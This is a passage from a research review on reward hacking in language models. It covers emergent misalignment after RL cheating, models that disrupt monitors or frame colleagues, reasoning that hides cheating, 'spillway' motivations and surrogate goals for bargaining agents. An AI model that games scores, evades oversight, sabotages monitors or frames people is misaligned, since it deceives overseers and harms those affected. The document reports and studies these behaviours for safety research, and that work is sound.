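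| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to favour good replies over bad ones | One of the two best for Qwen |
| Safe LoRA | Limits weight changes to directions associated with earlier safety training | Worse than the other methods for Qwen, and poor for Gemma |
| O-LoRA | Keeps the updates for the task and the good examples in separate directions | Ineffective |

Every method involved a trade-off between learning the task and preventing the unwanted behaviour. The Gemma results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking of methods for that model is uncertain.

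Mixing in the good examples at normal weight made Qwen's general behaviour slightly worse. The replies came from a dataset of comparisons, and some were good only relative to a worse reply, which may explain the result. The KL penalty used the same data but compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, so it depended less on the quality of the replies. Mixing in a more varied set of safety examples also gave better results.

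The good examples worked best on topics close to their own. For instance, Gemma stopped confirming wrong greatest common divisors only when the good examples corrected that same kind of error. A developer who adds contrast cases about renaming files may therefore stop the model from asking unnecessary questions about renaming, but not about calendars.

Azarbal and colleagues examined this in a toy experiment, where they taught Gemma to choose a colour based on the position of a point and a trigger word, such as "pizza" or "dog". They then changed the rule for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero, as it would if the model applied the new rule to all words.

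Adding 20 examples with one word from another category restored the correct colours for that word, but usually not for other words in its category. With five words, accuracy improved across the category and often in other categories too. Accuracy was hardest to restore on words for negative emotions, perhaps because they are so similar to words for positive ones. It was easiest to restore on random strings, where adding one string recovered much of the accuracy on others.

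The five words came with five times as many examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more triggers from that of more data. But it does show that a model can score perfectly on a proxy while still failing at nearly everything the proxy stands for.

### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

A model that exploits a flawed score might also behave badly in other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in the company's production coding environments became misaligned in unrelated tests. Training on insecure code leads to similar emergent misalignment, but those models were given bad answers to copy, while these were rewarded for their own cheating through reinforcement learning.

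Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because they lack access to Claude's weights and Anthropic's training environments. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported an open version from the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family, on programming problems with three loopholes that let the models pass the tests without solving the problem.

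In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the loopholes, such as news articles and blog posts, and then practised without hints. All four models learned to cheat under most settings in the first version, but only the Olmo models learned to in the second.

The table shows the rates of misaligned behaviour in some of the worst runs. The general questions are the ones Betley and colleagues used to test for emergent misalignment. The other two tests measured whether a model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

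| Model | Source of information about loopholes | General questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Olmo 7B, first seed | Documents | 2.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | Documents | 3.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | Documents | 2.1% | 9.0% | 25.0% |

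Misalignment spread, but very unevenly. Framing a colleague accounted for most of the increase in the Olmo models, and the random seed made a large difference. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same environments with the loopholes closed. After training on the documents, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its control had also become somewhat misaligned.

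The documents seem to have increased misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B even before reinforcement learning, an effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. Some of the misalignment in this version of the experiment may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

When Golechha and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, those given a stronger KL penalty often wrote out an honest attempt to solve the problem and then used a loophole anyway. They also showed less misalignment than models trained without the penalty. The comparison covered only a few runs, but it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal cheating, especially when training includes a KL penalty.

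In a later experiment, also in 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a wide variety of coding environments. They provided no hints or documents, so the models had to discover the loopholes themselves. Both learned to cheat, and both cheated more in new environments. GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat.

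But this cheating didn't lead to wider misalignment. On the six tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. The researchers tried to make misalignment more likely by telling the models during training that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable. The models soon went back to cheating, but their misalignment scores hardly changed.

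Even the cheating generalised unevenly. The models exploited loopholes similar to those in training, but in less familiar environments they often tried one idea and stopped. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward.

Models trained on minor reward hacking can also start to cheat in more serious ways. Other researchers generated 8,993 tasks in which the prompt explained how the reward would be calculated. In one task, a drone surveying a burnt warehouse earned a point for every hot spot it recorded and carried a torch that could create more. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach GPT-4.1 to maximise the reward on about 750 tasks in which cheating caused only minor harm.

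On tasks with oversight where cheating caused serious harm, the rate of successful cheating rose from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks had no oversight, the rate on the same tests still rose from 23% to 50%, although the model had to evade oversight without having seen examples of it. GPT-4.1 mini generalised much less in this second case.

The training and test tasks had the same structure, so the model may have learned a rule such as "do whatever the prompt says will earn the most points". Applying that rule to the test tasks is a much smaller generalisation than going from cheating on a programming problem to framing a colleague. It would still be a serious problem for the deletion assistant, which, if it learned to ask pointless questions for points, might also exploit a score for completing payments.

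### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, which explains some of their apparent disagreement. In both the experiment without hints or documents and the one with GPT-4.1, cheating generalised to some new scored tasks. The studies do disagree about misconduct where there is no obvious reward. The Anthropic study and the open reproduction found some, while the experiment without hints or documents found almost none.

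Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after supervised fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models generalised a tendency to cheat across coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models. Golechha and colleagues suggest that Claude may associate cheating more strongly with immorality than open models do, or may have a more consistent character for the cheating to affect. When they fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, its overall misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points, so Olmo may be less prone to this kind of generalisation.

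That can't fully explain the near-zero results for GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi, because both became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. The training method may matter more, since reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. A model that treats cheating as an ordinary way to finish a task may not connect it with malice.

Information about cheating could create that connection. The Anthropic study and the open reproduction both gave the models documents or prompts about loopholes, while the later experiment gave them neither. Documents can't be essential, because both earlier studies found some misalignment with prompts alone, but a prompt that describes cheating might have the same effect.

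The effect of using more varied loopholes is harder to predict. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised three loopholes, and that a wider range would force a model to learn a general tendency to cheat, leading to more misalignment. The later experiment used a wider range and found less misalignment. Its researchers suggest that many different loopholes may encourage a model to learn separate tricks. But the two experiments also differed in their models, prompts and environments, so comparing them is not a fair test of either explanation.

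Some misalignment may also have gone unnoticed. If cheating became linked to the layout of coding tasks, general questions might not reveal it, as happened with conditionally misaligned models. The most useful next experiment would be to train one model in one set of environments, with and without the documents, and test each version with and without cues from training. The deletion assistant's developer can run the same tests, and should add tasks that have other exploitable scores.

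### Giving reward hacking a harmless outlet

Developers can't remove every flaw from a score, so some researchers want to control what a model learns from the remaining flaws. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* compares the idea to the spillway of a dam, which releases excess water through a safe channel. Before reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a mild preference for scoring well on the current task. If a flawed test then rewards cheating, training should strengthen this preference instead of something more dangerous, such as a general tendency to seek power.

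The preference has to be easy to satisfy. When people use the model, the developer tells it that it will receive full marks whatever it does. Cheating then gains it nothing, so its other motivations, which the developer hopes are good, should determine its behaviour. For the deletion assistant, a guaranteed score would remove its reason to ask pointless questions.

Inoculation prompting also tries to contain reward hacking, but with an instruction in the training prompt. Redwood Research points out that a model may learn to ignore an instruction that always recommends cheating, since cheating earns the reward anyway. A spillway changes the model before that training starts, and a developer could combine the two methods.

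*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes a first experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave the model coding problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The model could see the tests and pass them by copying the expected answers into its program.

To create the spillway, they first trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, an invented AI with the intended preference. They then added 200 examples in which PRISM-4 cheated because its score wasn't guaranteed. During reinforcement learning, they told the model in the prompts that its score wasn't guaranteed, and in the final test they told it that its score was guaranteed.

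| Method | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and 200 examples | About 10% |
| Spillway documents only | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that described the exact trick | About 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the models with inoculation prompts had no extra training before reinforcement learning. The 200 examples also used the same trick that reinforcement learning later rewarded. A developer who knew the trick in advance could often detect it and remove the reward. The general inoculation prompt didn't identify the trick, so it better matches the situation in which a developer would need a spillway.

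Conditionalisation could explain much of the result, because almost any change to the training prompt might have reduced the cheating. A good control would change a similar number of words without promising a score.

The model hadn't fully learned the intended preference either. When its score wasn't guaranteed, it cheated even on simple problems that it could have solved honestly for full marks, probably because all 200 examples showed cheating. Since every problem used in reinforcement learning was flawed, the model also learned no skills that the developer would want to keep. A realistic test would have to show that the spillway suppresses cheating without suppressing new skills.

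Redwood Research acknowledges several other risks:

- Presenting score-seeking as acceptable could make cheating more common.
- A model might associate its new skills with earning a score, and work less hard once the score is guaranteed.
- A guaranteed score wouldn't stop tricks that have become automatic.
- A single preference for scoring well could make a model better at planning deception than a collection of separate tricks would.

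For these reasons, Redwood Research proposes the spillway as a backup. Developers who are confident they can train a well-behaved model by other means may be better off without it.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a proxy that a developer adds to make threats against an AI agent's user less harmful. Suppose an agent negotiates for a business owner, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile adverts unless the owner leaves the market. The owner could tell the agent to treat a threat to burn $100 just as seriously. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business suffers no harm.

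This requires very precise generalisation. The agent should respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat, but it shouldn't try to prevent money from burning in other situations. The surrogate threat must also take as many of the rival's resources as the original one. If it took fewer, the rival could have a reason to make more threats, which would be a form of adversarial Goodhart.

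Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each one had an ordinary threat, a matching threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** one prompt explains the surrogate goal and asks the model to adopt it.
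- **Fine-tuning:** the model learns to answer threats to burn money as it would answer the matching ordinary threats.
- **Three steps:** separate prompts detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and answer the rewritten version.
- **Three steps with fine-tuning:** a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

For full fine-tuning, they trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. The training data also included ordinary threats, to preserve the model's usual responses, and pointless threats, which it learned to refuse. They applied the prompting and three-step methods to several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

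To look for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. They also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. The percentages below are approximate changes in how often the agent acted to save the money.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat | Standard tests |
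|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse than the others | Slightly over 5% | Much lower scores for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% | Little or no effect |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% | Little or no effect |

The three-step method has few side effects because it leaves most prompts unchanged. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the agent answers the original prompt as usual. Simple prompting puts the surrogate goal in every conversation. Without written reasoning, the change in scenarios with no threat then rose above 10%. Claude 3 Opus also did much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions.

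As in some of the inoculation experiments, the source of the training answers mattered. GPT-3.5 did better after training on its own answers than after training on GPT-4's, though GPT-4 was the stronger model. None of GPT-3.5's own answers mentioned surrogate goals. The model learned to respond to a threat to burn money as if it were an ordinary threat, without any explanation of why.

The experiment used models that are now old, and the agents could only give in or refuse. Real negotiations allow many other responses, and it may be unclear which response to a threat to burn money matches a given response to hostile adverts. A surrogate goal also works only if the other side believes the agent has it. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threats.

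Fine-tuning had its largest side effect in scenarios where money burns without a threat. The training data included contrast cases with other threats, but none of this kind. The prompt that explained the surrogate goal may account for part of the 9% change, since prompting alone also changed behaviour in these scenarios. Adding some of these scenarios to the training data, with the original model's answers, would show how much of the side effect contrast cases could remove.
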